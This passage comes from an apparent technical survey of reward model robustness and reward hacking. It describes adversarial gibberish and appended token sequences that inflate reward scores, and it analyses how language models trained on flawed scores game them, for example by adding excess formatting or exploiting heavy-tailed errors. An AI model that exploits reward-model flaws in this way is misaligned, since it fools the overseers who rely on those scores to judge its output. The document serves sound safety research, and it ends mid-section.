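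TextFooler stays close to an ordinary response, so it rarely makes the response clearly worse. Adv-RM writes a new response from scratch, so its success isn't evidence that the score changes sharply between similar texts. For example, a score that rose by 1 point for every 100 words would be smooth, but anyone could raise it without limit by padding the response.

Some successful attacks do lie in smooth regions. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution. They found a 100-token sequence that, when added to flawed solutions, raised a small model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Slightly altered versions of the sequence also scored highly, so the high scores were not confined to one exact sequence. The same method raised a larger model's score only from 0.29 to 0.35 and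 lowered a third model's score.

Weaknesses also differed between the models that Adv-RM attacked. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. The method partly explains why attacks on the larger model failed on the smaller one, because the smaller one served as the second reward model in those attacks. Adv-RM would miss any weakness that both models shared.

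Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 attack responses to a reward model's training data as rejected examples. After two rounds of attack and retraining, Adv-RM no longer succeeded against the model, whose RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. A different or more thorough search might still succeed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that one form of training seemed to protect models until the researchers made the search deeper and wider.

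Attacks can also use meaningless text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to produce nonsense strings that scored highly with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2.

| Response | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish from the first attack | 33.64 | 97.6% |
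| Gibberish from the second attack | 43.78 | 100% |

On the Bradley–Terry scale, the first attack's 16-point lead means that only about one person in ten million would prefer GPT-5's answer.

### When errors don't lower the score

Both process reward models in Tiwari and colleagues' study were very smooth under rewording. Rephrasing a solution or changing its level of detail moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. A test that used only paraphrases would have made both models look excellent, but one of them usually scored a solution just as high when the researchers attached it to an unrelated question. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the same model gave some solutions the lowest possible score but barely changed its scores for many others.

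Models that score whole responses miss errors too. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A correct one-sentence answer scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

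RM-Bench contains a right and a wrong response to each prompt, each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In easy comparisons, the right response has the more elaborate style. In normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the wrong response is more elaborate. A leading reward model in 2024 was only 46.6% accurate on hard comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports much better results for its 2025 models:

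| Size of base model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| 4 billion | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% |
| 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

Larger base models scored 15 points higher than smaller ones on hard comparisons, but almost the same on easy ones. They were probably better at recognizing the error, which matters most when style favors the wrong answer. Even the largest model scored 22 points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones, although only the style differed.

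The position of an error can also matter. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) inserted false statements or harmful content into responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and put a true or harmless counterpart at the same place in the paired response. A Skywork reward model detected insertions best near the end of the text. GPT-4o was worst at detecting those in the middle, and its accuracy generally fell as responses got longer. Careful readers would seldom care less about a false statement because of where it appeared.

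Most reward models that output only a score were about 70% accurate on mathematical reasoning in the same benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. The best language model judge reached 90.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute this advantage to written reasoning, which lets a judge work through a solution before choosing.

Planted errors may make reward models look more sensitive than they are. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared errors that a model was told to make with errors that occurred naturally, and reward models were worse at detecting the natural ones.

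### Teaching a reward model which changes matter

A reward model needs to ignore some changes and react strongly to others. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that trains for both. A language model lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of those qualities. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

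Crome trains the reward model to ignore irrelevant features by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and teaching the model to score them equally. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so the model shouldn't score one higher for its length or formatting. Srivastava and colleagues also tried treating paraphrases as ties, but they warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content.

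The table shows results for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with responses to other prompts. Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct reWordBench, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 26% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 22% |
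| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 20% |

Crome improved accuracy on both benchmarks, whereas the paraphrase penalty raised it on one and lowered it on the other. But Crome still lost a fifth of its accuracy under the transformations, only slightly less than RRM did.

### Measuring paraphrase sensitivity

The raw change in score under paraphrase is hard to interpret, because reward models use different scales. A simple solution is to divide it by the usual gap between chosen and rejected responses:

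S = (average of |r(x, y) − r(x, y′)|) / (average of r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here y′ is again a paraphrase of y. Suppose a reward model gives these invented scores:

| Pair | Chosen | Chosen, paraphrased | Rejected | Change under paraphrase | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Average | | | | 0.5 | 2.0 |

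S is 0.5/2.0, or 0.25, so rewording a response changes its score by a quarter of the usual difference between a chosen and a rejected response. Multiplying every score by 10 would not change S.

S also gives a rough estimate of how often paraphrasing would reverse a ranking. If the two responses' scores shift independently and the shifts are normally distributed, a pair with the average gap reverses about 1% of the time when S is 0.25, 13% when it is 0.5 and 29% when it is 1. Pairs with smaller gaps reverse more often. S depends on how easy the test pairs are, so comparisons between models are fair only on the same pairs.

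Existing methods measure slightly different things. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) divides the variance of a language model judge's scores across rewordings by the variance when it scores the same text repeatedly. This separates the effect of wording from the judge's randomness, but the divisor would be zero for most reward models, because they give identical text identical scores. Zang and colleagues divide the average loss of confidence by its standard deviation. This detects consistent effects regardless of their size, so an average loss of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets the same result as an average loss of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

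A reward model could achieve a low S by giving every response nearly the same score for its meaning and a large bonus for politeness, so a low S isn't enough. Sensitivity to errors can be calculated with the same division. Suppose that, in the invented example, changing the 12-kilogram child's paracetamol dose from 180 milligrams to 400 lowers the score by 0.1. The error sensitivity is then 0.1/2.0, or 0.05. Rewording the answer therefore moves its score five times as far as recommending more than twice the child's maximum dose.

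### Rough scores and rough preferences

A reward model could be rough because human preferences are rough or because it learned smooth preferences badly. The gibberish attacks clearly exploit bad learning. Annotators almost never compare meaningless strings, so their choices barely constrain how a reward model scores them. Random strings scored low, so unfamiliar text doesn't automatically get a high score. But there are so many possible strings that a search can succeed even if only a tiny fraction of them score highly by accident. This explanation works less well for paraphrases, which resemble the texts people compared.

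For paraphrases, the effect of retraining is more informative. Wu and colleagues kept the human ratings and added only a penalty for roughness, and accuracy on transformed texts rose in three of the four subsets. This suggests that much of the roughness came from fitting a flexible model to limited data. The result isn't conclusive, because the benchmark assumes that paraphrasing doesn't change which response people prefer. If it did, the benchmark would have counted the right answer as a mistake. Accuracy on the original texts also fell by 2 to 6 points, either because the model stopped using quirks of the benchmark or because it lost distinctions that people care about.

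The differences between models also suggest that the error comes from fitting the reward models. If people liked text without punctuation, reward models trained on their choices should tend to score it highly, but only one of the three that Adv-RM attacked did.

Image classifiers learn from human labels, yet changing an image's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. People's judgment of the image stays the same, so a model can be much less smooth than the judgments it learned from. The closest equivalent in text is replacing letters with look-alike characters. The analogy is weaker for visible edits, because changing one word or digit can reverse a considered preference, and a good reward model's score should then change sharply.

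Testing human preference requires showing the same edits to people. Two groups would choose between the original responses. Later, the first group would choose between the same responses again, and the second would choose between paraphrases of them. The first group is a control because people may change some answers even when the text stays the same. Recorded preference would be rough under paraphrase only if the second group changed its choices clearly more often than the first.

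## How much data the structure saves

If preference had no structure, learning it would take far more comparisons than preference datasets usually contain. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that estimating N unrelated scores takes on the order of N log N random comparisons. For 100,000 responses, that is more than a million comparisons, but preference datasets usually compare each response only once, which gives 50,000. Arena rankings can estimate a separate score for each chatbot because they rank so few of them. One arena had 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, or about 26,000 per chatbot, counting each vote for both chatbots compared.

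A reward model needs less data because it assumes that the scores of different responses are related. The savings depend heavily on which relation it assumes. In the table, n is the number of comparisons.

| Assumption about the score | Error shrinks in proportion to | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in d known features | √(d/n) | 4 times as much |
| Linear, but only s of the d features matter | √(s log(d/s)/n) | 4 times |
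| Linear, with rank r across people described by p facts each | √(r(p + d)/n) | 4 times |
| Smooth (α = 1) on a 2-dimensional set | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Smooth (α = 1) on a 10-dimensional set | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |

### Linear scores

The linear case assumes that the true score is w·φ(x, y), where φ is a known, fixed list of d features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to n comparisons gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of at most

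C√((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

The error is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the score gaps between the compared responses, and C doesn't depend on d or n. Going from 10 features to 4,096, the length of φ in Llama-3.1-8B, multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given error by about 410. For any d, four times the data halves the error.

C can be large because the size of a gap is hard to estimate from lopsided votes. A gap of 4 points gives the better response 98.2% of the votes, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. If the largest possible score rises from 2 to 5, the bound requires about 250 times as many comparisons. For rankings, n is the number of rankings, so the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses count as one observation.

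Any score is linear if there are enough features, but if every response has its own feature, d is the number of responses and the linearity assumption saves no data. It saves data when a short list of good features is enough, and the theorem takes that list as given. In practice the list comes from a pretrained language model, and d is the number of directions in a representation the model has already learned. With d = 10, the bound covers the data needed to weight ten features such as accuracy and warmth, but not the data needed to learn to recognize them. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's reward training could also change φ, which their theorem doesn't cover.

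### Few relevant features, or few patterns across people

If only s of the d features have non-zero weight, the learner needs less data. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses a smartphone only by its price, camera and interface. The paper proves that the best achievable squared error from n comparisons is of order s log(d/s)/n, compared with d/n when every feature may matter. If 10 of 4,096 features matter, s log(d/s) is about 60, so the learner needs about 68 times fewer comparisons. If those 10 features were known in advance, it would need about 410 times fewer.

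The method that achieves this rate tries all of the about 4 × 10²⁹ possible sets of ten features. A practical alternative, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, does nearly as well if the features vary together in a suitable way. Otherwise, its guarantee is weaker, and halving the error takes 16 times the data.

Sparsity also depends on how we represent the features. A score that depends only on accuracy needs two non-zero weights if the entries of φ are accuracy plus warmth and accuracy minus warmth. The features of a sparse autoencoder may be a better starting point than the raw entries of φ, and using a large dictionary of them requires little extra data. Going from 4,096 candidate features to 49,000 raises s log(d/s) only from 60 to 85 when s is 10.

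Yao and colleagues found that methods favoring sparse weights predicted choices in language-model data better than standard methods did. This is only weak evidence that preference is sparse, because penalizing weights often reduces overfitting even when many features matter.

Low rank can save data when people's preferences differ. In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) describe each person by a list u of p known facts, such as age and education. Their score is u·Θφ(x, y), where Θ is a p × d table with a weight for each combination of a fact and a feature. If the table has rank r, it can be described by only about r(p + d) numbers. With 20 facts, 4,096 features and rank 3, that is 12,348 numbers instead of 81,920, so the learner needs about a seventh as many comparisons. Their guarantee limits how far responses chosen by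 a cautious method fall short of the best ones.

Since r(p + d) is always larger than d, low rank reduces the extra data needed to model differences between people, but not the data needed to learn what they have in common. Once the shared part is known, each new person adds only a few unknown weights. Lee and colleagues' method had smaller shortfalls than earlier methods on PersonalLLM, but the simulated users in PersonalLLM were built to have low-rank preferences.

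### Smooth scores

Smoothness alone is a much weaker assumption. Suppose the responses lie on a d-dimensional set, and the scores of two responses differ by at most a constant times the distance between them raised to the power α. The standard result is that estimating such a function from n noisy measurements gives an error of order n^(−α/(2α + d)).

The case α = 1 shows where this comes from, if we divide the set into cells and estimate one score per cell. Halving the error requires cells half as wide, and so 2^d times as many cells. Each cell also needs four times as many measurements to halve the noise. The total is 4 × 2^d times the data, which is 16 times for two dimensions and 4,096 times for ten.

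For other values of α, the factor is 4 × 2^(d/α). When α is above 1, the score's slope also changes gradually, so high dimensions add less to the data needed. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes 128 times the data when α is 2 and 8 times when α is 10, but 4.2 million times when α is 1/2. Preferences that depend on a single digit therefore probably require the most data to learn from smoothness alone.

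Smoothness alone can't explain why reward models work. If responses varied freely in all 4,096 directions of φ and α were 1, the factor would have more than 1,200 digits. Either responses vary in far fewer ways, or the score has a simpler form in φ, such as a linear one.

Some guarantees for learning from comparisons are weaker than the standard result. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove an error bound that shrinks as n^(−α/(2α + 2d)). With α = 1, halving this bound takes 64 times the data in two dimensions and 4.2 million times in ten. For the bound in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025), the corresponding figures are 256 times and 17 million times. But the actual error may fall faster than these upper bounds. Sun and colleagues bound the error in predicted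 choice probabilities, and their rate matches the standard one if nearly unanimous choices are rare enough. So the slower rates may come more from the proofs than from the difficulty of learning from choices.

Li and colleagues also assume that the score depends on a few smooth features, and say their theorem explains why small preference datasets are enough. They justify the assumption by citing studies in which small datasets were enough, so the explanation is partly circular. Those datasets might also have been enough because pretraining had supplied good features, or because the tests were easy.

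Clear preferences make it easier to pick the best response, even though lopsided votes give little information about how much better it is. Luo, Ge and colleagues bound the average score lost by choosing the response that the reward model ranks first. In general, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the model's squared error, so reducing that error eightfold only halves the bound. If the best response always leads by a clear margin, the same reduction cuts the bound eightfold. In their simulations, the loss rose as they replaced more of the comparisons with ones whose outcomes were nearly random.

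### The estimate of 200 times fewer demonstrations

The LessWrong post that argues for a low-dimensional bottleneck in human values estimates that learning complex values with 1,000 dimensions would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, and that having only about ten dimensions would reduce this by a factor of about 200.

The formula comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner watches an expert perform a task, such as driving, without seeing the reward that the expert is pursuing. The reward is a weighted sum of k known features. To do nearly as well as the expert, it is enough to see m demonstrations, where

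m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is how far the learner may fall short of the expert's total reward, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts relative to the one before.

With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for ten. The ratio is 177, so these settings roughly reproduce the post's figures.

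Most of the 21 billion comes from dividing by (ε(1 − γ))², which multiplies the number by a million and doesn't depend on how complicated values are. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can reach 100, so an ε of 0.1 requires accuracy to one part in a thousand. Judging a single response involves no later steps, so γ would be 0. The formula then gives 2.1 million demonstrations for 1,000 features and 12,000 for ten.

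The formula also gives a number of demonstrations that is enough but may be more than needed. Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a driving simulator with 15 features. Judged by eye, it imitated each of five driving styles after one two-minute demonstration of that style. With the settings above, the formula gives 192 million demonstrations for 15 features.

Even the factor of 177 depends on the proof. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, analyze a similar method and remove the k in front of the logarithm. Each demonstration informs the estimates of all k features at once, and the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1, so the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any one feature's average. More features then matter only because more averages could be wrong by chance. They believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's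 method. If so, going from 1,000 features to ten would save a factor of only 1.8.

Moving from demonstrations to comparisons changes the calculation again. A comparison provides at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration can show hundreds of decisions. The goal is different too. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learner performs about as well as the expert, but say that it may never recover the expert's reward. A reward model has to score responses that no expert has demonstrated. The bounds for linear and sparse scores are therefore more relevant:

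| Bound | Data | Saving from 1,000 dimensions to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Demonstrations | 177 times |
| Syed and Schapire | Demonstrations | 1.8 times |
| Linear score, the ten features known | Comparisons | 100 times |
| Sparse score, ten unknown features among 1,000 | Comparisons | 22 times |

The post is therefore right that low dimension can save a lot of data, but its formula doesn't show that high-dimensional values would be impossible to learn. The figures in the table are also for a learner that already has the features. Even if the brain has a narrow channel, a reward model would still have to learn what passes through it.

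### A bend at 150 comparisons

The post also proposes a test. If values have about k dimensions, predictions of people's choices should improve quickly at first, then level off after somewhere between k log k and k² comparisons. The post's estimate for ten dimensions is around 150 comparisons.

For k = 10, k log k is 23 and k² is 100. The post gives both only as orders of magnitude, so an unknown constant could multiply either one, and 150 is a guess.

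In the linear theory, the excess penalty, the part of the average penalty that better weights could remove, shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, with no sharp bend. Doubling the data therefore roughly halves it. The curve for 1,000 features has the same shape as the curve for ten, stretched by a factor of 100 along the data axis. The point where a curve flattens is therefore some evidence about d, but it also depends on how noisy the choices are and how large the score gaps are.

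Researchers could learn more by plotting the excess penalty against the number of comparisons on logarithmic axes and measuring the slope. Suppose the excess is 0.1 after 1,000 comparisons. After 10,000, it should be about 0.01 if the score is linear in known features, but about 0.07 if the score is only smooth with α = 1 on a ten-dimensional set. But researchers would first have to estimate the lowest achievable penalty, which is not zero because people's choices are noisy.

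### What learning curves show

The clearest curve with a known number of factors comes from Barreto and colleagues, who simulated users whose tastes depended on 13 features. Accuracy for a new user had almost leveled off after 30 comparisons, although under the post's rule, the bend for 13 features would come after more than 150. But the model had already learned useful features from other users, so the curve shows only how many comparisons it takes to find one person's weights.

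Results with real people also suggest that adapting to one person takes little data. Shenfeld and colleagues needed only 10 to 20 answers from a new user, and LoRe needed even fewer on PRISM. But both methods had learned their shared scores beforehand, and so few comparisons are not enough to detect weak preferences.

Learning the shared part takes more data. On Reddit summaries, a single shared score was still becoming more accurate when the data grew from 100 to 150 comparisons per training worker. Both training sets had far more than 150 comparisons in total, so accuracy was still rising past the point where the post would expect it to level off. However, the method had to find weights for a 4,096-entry representation. Accuracy might have leveled off sooner with a shorter list of good features, so this result doesn't show that preference has many dimensions.

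A learning curve can also level off for reasons unrelated to dimension. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trained reward models for simulated robot tasks on 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model improved slightly, then stopped. According to the paper, more data reinforced the model's reliance on features that accompanied success in training but didn't cause it. A version that also learned from stated reasons for the choices kept improving. Someone who saw only the Bradley–Terry curve might conclude that the preference was simple and the model had learned all of it.

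The same could happen with text. If annotators usually prefer warm answers and rarely notice wrong doses, more of the same data would only refine a reward model's estimate of how much warmth matters. New comparisons from the same few annotators have another limit, because Barreto and colleagues' bound doesn't reach zero when the number of annotators is fixed.

### Why rare cases take longer

Average accuracy can level off long before a reward model has learned everything that matters. Suppose there are three kinds of pair, and a different feature determines the better response in each kind. The better response wins 72% of the votes in every pair, so a model predicts 72% of choices correctly if it has learned the relevant feature and 50% if it hasn't. Reliably telling 72% from 50% takes about 40 comparisons of the relevant kind.

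| Deciding feature | Share of pairs | Total comparisons needed | Average accuracy once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 90% | 44 | 69.8% |
| Tone | 9.9% | 404 | 71.98% |
| A dangerous dose | 0.1% | 40,000 | 72.00% |

The curve bends sharply after about 50 comparisons and looks flat after about 400. At that point the model has learned nothing about doses, and learning about them would raise average accuracy by 0.02 points. A test set of 2,000 pairs would contain about two that involve doses, and measured accuracy would vary by about 1 point through chance alone.

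The guarantee for linear scores has the same gap, because it limits only the average error over the pairs in the data. If one pair in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose that should lower a response's score by 5 points, a model that gives no penalty for it could still have a root-mean-square error of only 0.16 points.

More data of the same kind may not help with features that the data rarely cover. Zhu and colleagues construct a choice among four options in which the option with the highest fitted score is on average at least 0.1 points worse than the best one, however many comparisons are collected. In the same example, a method that lowers scores where data are sparse keeps shrinking this gap as data accumulate.

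They also suggest choosing new pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover worst. In the example above, about 40 comparisons between texts that differ in the dose would provide as much information about doses as 40,000 ordinary ones. Fewer would be enough if pharmacists made the comparisons, because they would notice the error more often. But this rule exposes the gap only if φ already distinguishes a safe dose from a dangerous one. Otherwise, someone who knows that doses matter has to write the pairs deliberately.

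## What the shape of preference implies for reward hacking

If considered preference is simple and smooth, reward hacking might seem easy to prevent. The hopeful argument runs as follows:

1. Considered preference depends on a few features of a text and changes gradually with them.
2. A manageable number of comparisons is therefore enough to learn it.
3. The reward model's score is then close to considered preference.
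4. A language model trained to maximize that score therefore writes better text.

The evidence that preference is simple is mixed, and annotators' oversights can make the score differ from considered preference no matter how much data there is. But even if preference is simple and annotators notice everything, the argument fails, because the score is close to considered preference only on texts like those annotators compared, and training can move the language model toward different texts.

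### Too much formatting

Let q be the quality of a response's content and b its amount of formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Suppose the true score, which represents considered preference, is q + 0.3b − 0.1b², so a little formatting helps and a lot hurts. The reward model has learned q + 0.3b from responses with b between 0 and 1.

| Formatting (b) | Effect on the true score | Effect on the learned score |
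|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.15 |
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| 1.5 | +0.225 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.9 |
| 10 | −7 | +3 |

At b = 1, the two scores differ by only 0.1. The formatted response would get 55.0% of votes against an unformatted one with the same content under the true score, and 57.4% under the learned score. At b = 10, the formatting adds 3 to the learned score and subtracts 7 from the true score. Both functions are smooth and depend on two features, yet a language model could raise the learned score indefinitely by adding formatting that makes its answers much worse.

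Collecting more data of the same kind would reveal the problem very slowly. A response with b = 0.5 beats one with b = 0 in 53.1% of votes, and a response with b = 1 beats one with b = 0.5 in 51.9%. The difference between those two rates is the only sign that the benefit is shrinking, and detecting it reliably takes about 25,000 comparisons of each kind. If annotators compared b = 0 with b = 10 instead, they would choose the unformatted response 99.9% of the time, so ten comparisons would be plenty.

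Knowing the right formula doesn't remove the risk either. If the reward model included a b² term but its weight was off by 0.01, the error would grow from 0.01 at b = 1 to 1 at b = 10.

Smoothness limits how quickly the error can grow, which is a reason to trust the learned score near the data but not to maximize it freely. Between b = 0 and b = 10, the true score never changes by more than 1.7 per unit of b, and the learned score changes by 0.3. Their difference can therefore grow by at most 2 per unit beyond the data. This limits the error to 0.3 at b = 1.1, but the limit rises to 18.1 at b = 10.

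### Attributes missing from the score

The learned score in the formatting example includes every relevant feature but has the wrong shape. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies scores that leave features out. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually requires less of another. A machine maximizes a score that includes only some of the attributes.

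They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that counts.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system maximizes only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none can fall below 0. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, true utility rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0.

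Optimizing a score that omits an attribute can cause arbitrarily large losses of utility if that attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is true of every incomplete score exactly when, for any level of utility, the feasible states above that level form a closed and bounded set.

This result matters for low-dimensional approximations of preference because they can leave out rare but dangerous errors. Safety would then be an omitted attribute, and training could reduce it wherever it conflicted with an attribute included in the score.

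However, attributes of text don't always compete. Under a 300-word limit, reassurance can take up the space needed for a warning about side effects, but the right paracetamol dose takes no more room than a wrong one, so the theorem doesn't imply that training would make doses wrong. The theorem also doesn't cover attributes like formatting, because it assumes that more of an attribute is always better.

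Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can benefit in this model if they keep updating the score as the state changes. For language models, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows the decline in true quality, with smaller gains each round.

### How far optimization can go

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers measure the distance in nats, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and original distributions of responses. Always choosing the highest-scoring of 700 responses from the original model moves the distribution by about 5.6 nats.

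In the formatting example, suppose the quality of the content stays fixed and formatting in the original model's responses is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. About 90% of responses then lie within the range of the data. The most efficient way to raise the learned score is to shift the whole distribution toward more formatting. A shift of m gives a KL divergence of m²/0.18 nats from the original model and changes the average true score by 0.2m − 0.1m².

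| KL divergence (nats) | Average formatting | Change in learned score | Change in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.0 | +0.15 | +0.075 |
| 5.6 | 1.5 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| 22 | 2.5 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 50 | 3.5 | +0.90 | −0.30 |
| 501 | 10 | +2.85 | −7.1 |

A penalty of ordinary strength would probably prevent the disaster at 501 nats, but it might not prevent the milder loss at 50.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar rise and fall with trained reward models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As language models optimized the smaller models' scores, the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that later work found similar declines with methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model.

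Those early curves didn't give a clear rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in their model, M comparisons and a KL divergence of K can raise the average true score by at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true scores and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4, so moving further than 6.4 nats can't raise this limit. A hundred times as much data would raise it by only 31%.

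They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons across 1,000 prompts. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the results and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M.

The good fit is surprising because the theory treats every response's true score as an independent random draw, so comparing some responses reveals nothing about others, as it would if preference were simple. If the true score were linear in a few known features, the same data could support much more optimization. The results therefore suggest that any structure the reward models learned allowed little extra optimization. This evidence is indirect, because the gold model's preferences may differ from people's and many slowly flattening curves look like the square root of a logarithm over a limited range.

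### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty works only if extreme errors in the learned score are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned score as the true score plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a language model can reach any average learned score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, without improving its text.

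If reward errors have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence from the original policy by very occasionally producing responses with enormous errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Raising their frequency to 1% increases the average score by about 15 and the KL divergence by 0.15 nats. Raising the frequency of errors above 100,000 to one response in 10,000 increases the average score by the same amount, but increases the divergence by only 0.0024 nats. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, a light tail, either change would increase the average score by about 10 and the divergence by about 10 nats.

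Reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the average true score grow without limit if the true score and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true score has no upper limit.

The weak point is the assumption that the error is independent of the true score. In the formatting example, the error, 0.1b², is light-tailed but largest where formatting does the most harm. Kwa and colleagues give another example, in which the true score follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero unless the true score is between −1 and 1, where it varies around an average of zero. Almost all responses with extremely high learned scores are then mediocre ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true score of these responses approaches 0. It should approach 1, because a response near the top of the range needs a slightly smaller error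 to reach the same learned score, but it stays bounded either way.

To check the tails of real reward models, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The scores were approximately normal, which means their tails were light. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences and found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Later attacks found gibberish that scored much higher, but a KL penalty should also deter strings that the original model would almost never write. The penalty offers much less protection against ordinary text that is slightly too long or too confident.

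### Training toward flat regions

Several experiments from 2026 use geometry to reduce reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on the gradient, which measures how strongly the average score responds to small changes in the language model's parameters. The penalty steers training toward flat regions, where such changes have little effect on the score.

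Their argument assumes that the true score has a Lipschitz constant L, so two responses a distance δ apart differ by at most Lδ. If the reward model puts them more than K apart, where K is larger than Lδ, it must be wrong. They prove that its average penalty on the language model's responses exceeds the true score's by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × (share of such pairs)

where σ is the logistic curve. For example, if 10% of pairs should differ by at most 0.1 points but the reward model separates them by more than 2, the excess is at least 0.025.

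The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the training preferences and judged the final responses against reference answers. On GSM8K, which contains school math problems, a small language model judged answers during training, and the table shows the share of answers that were actually correct.

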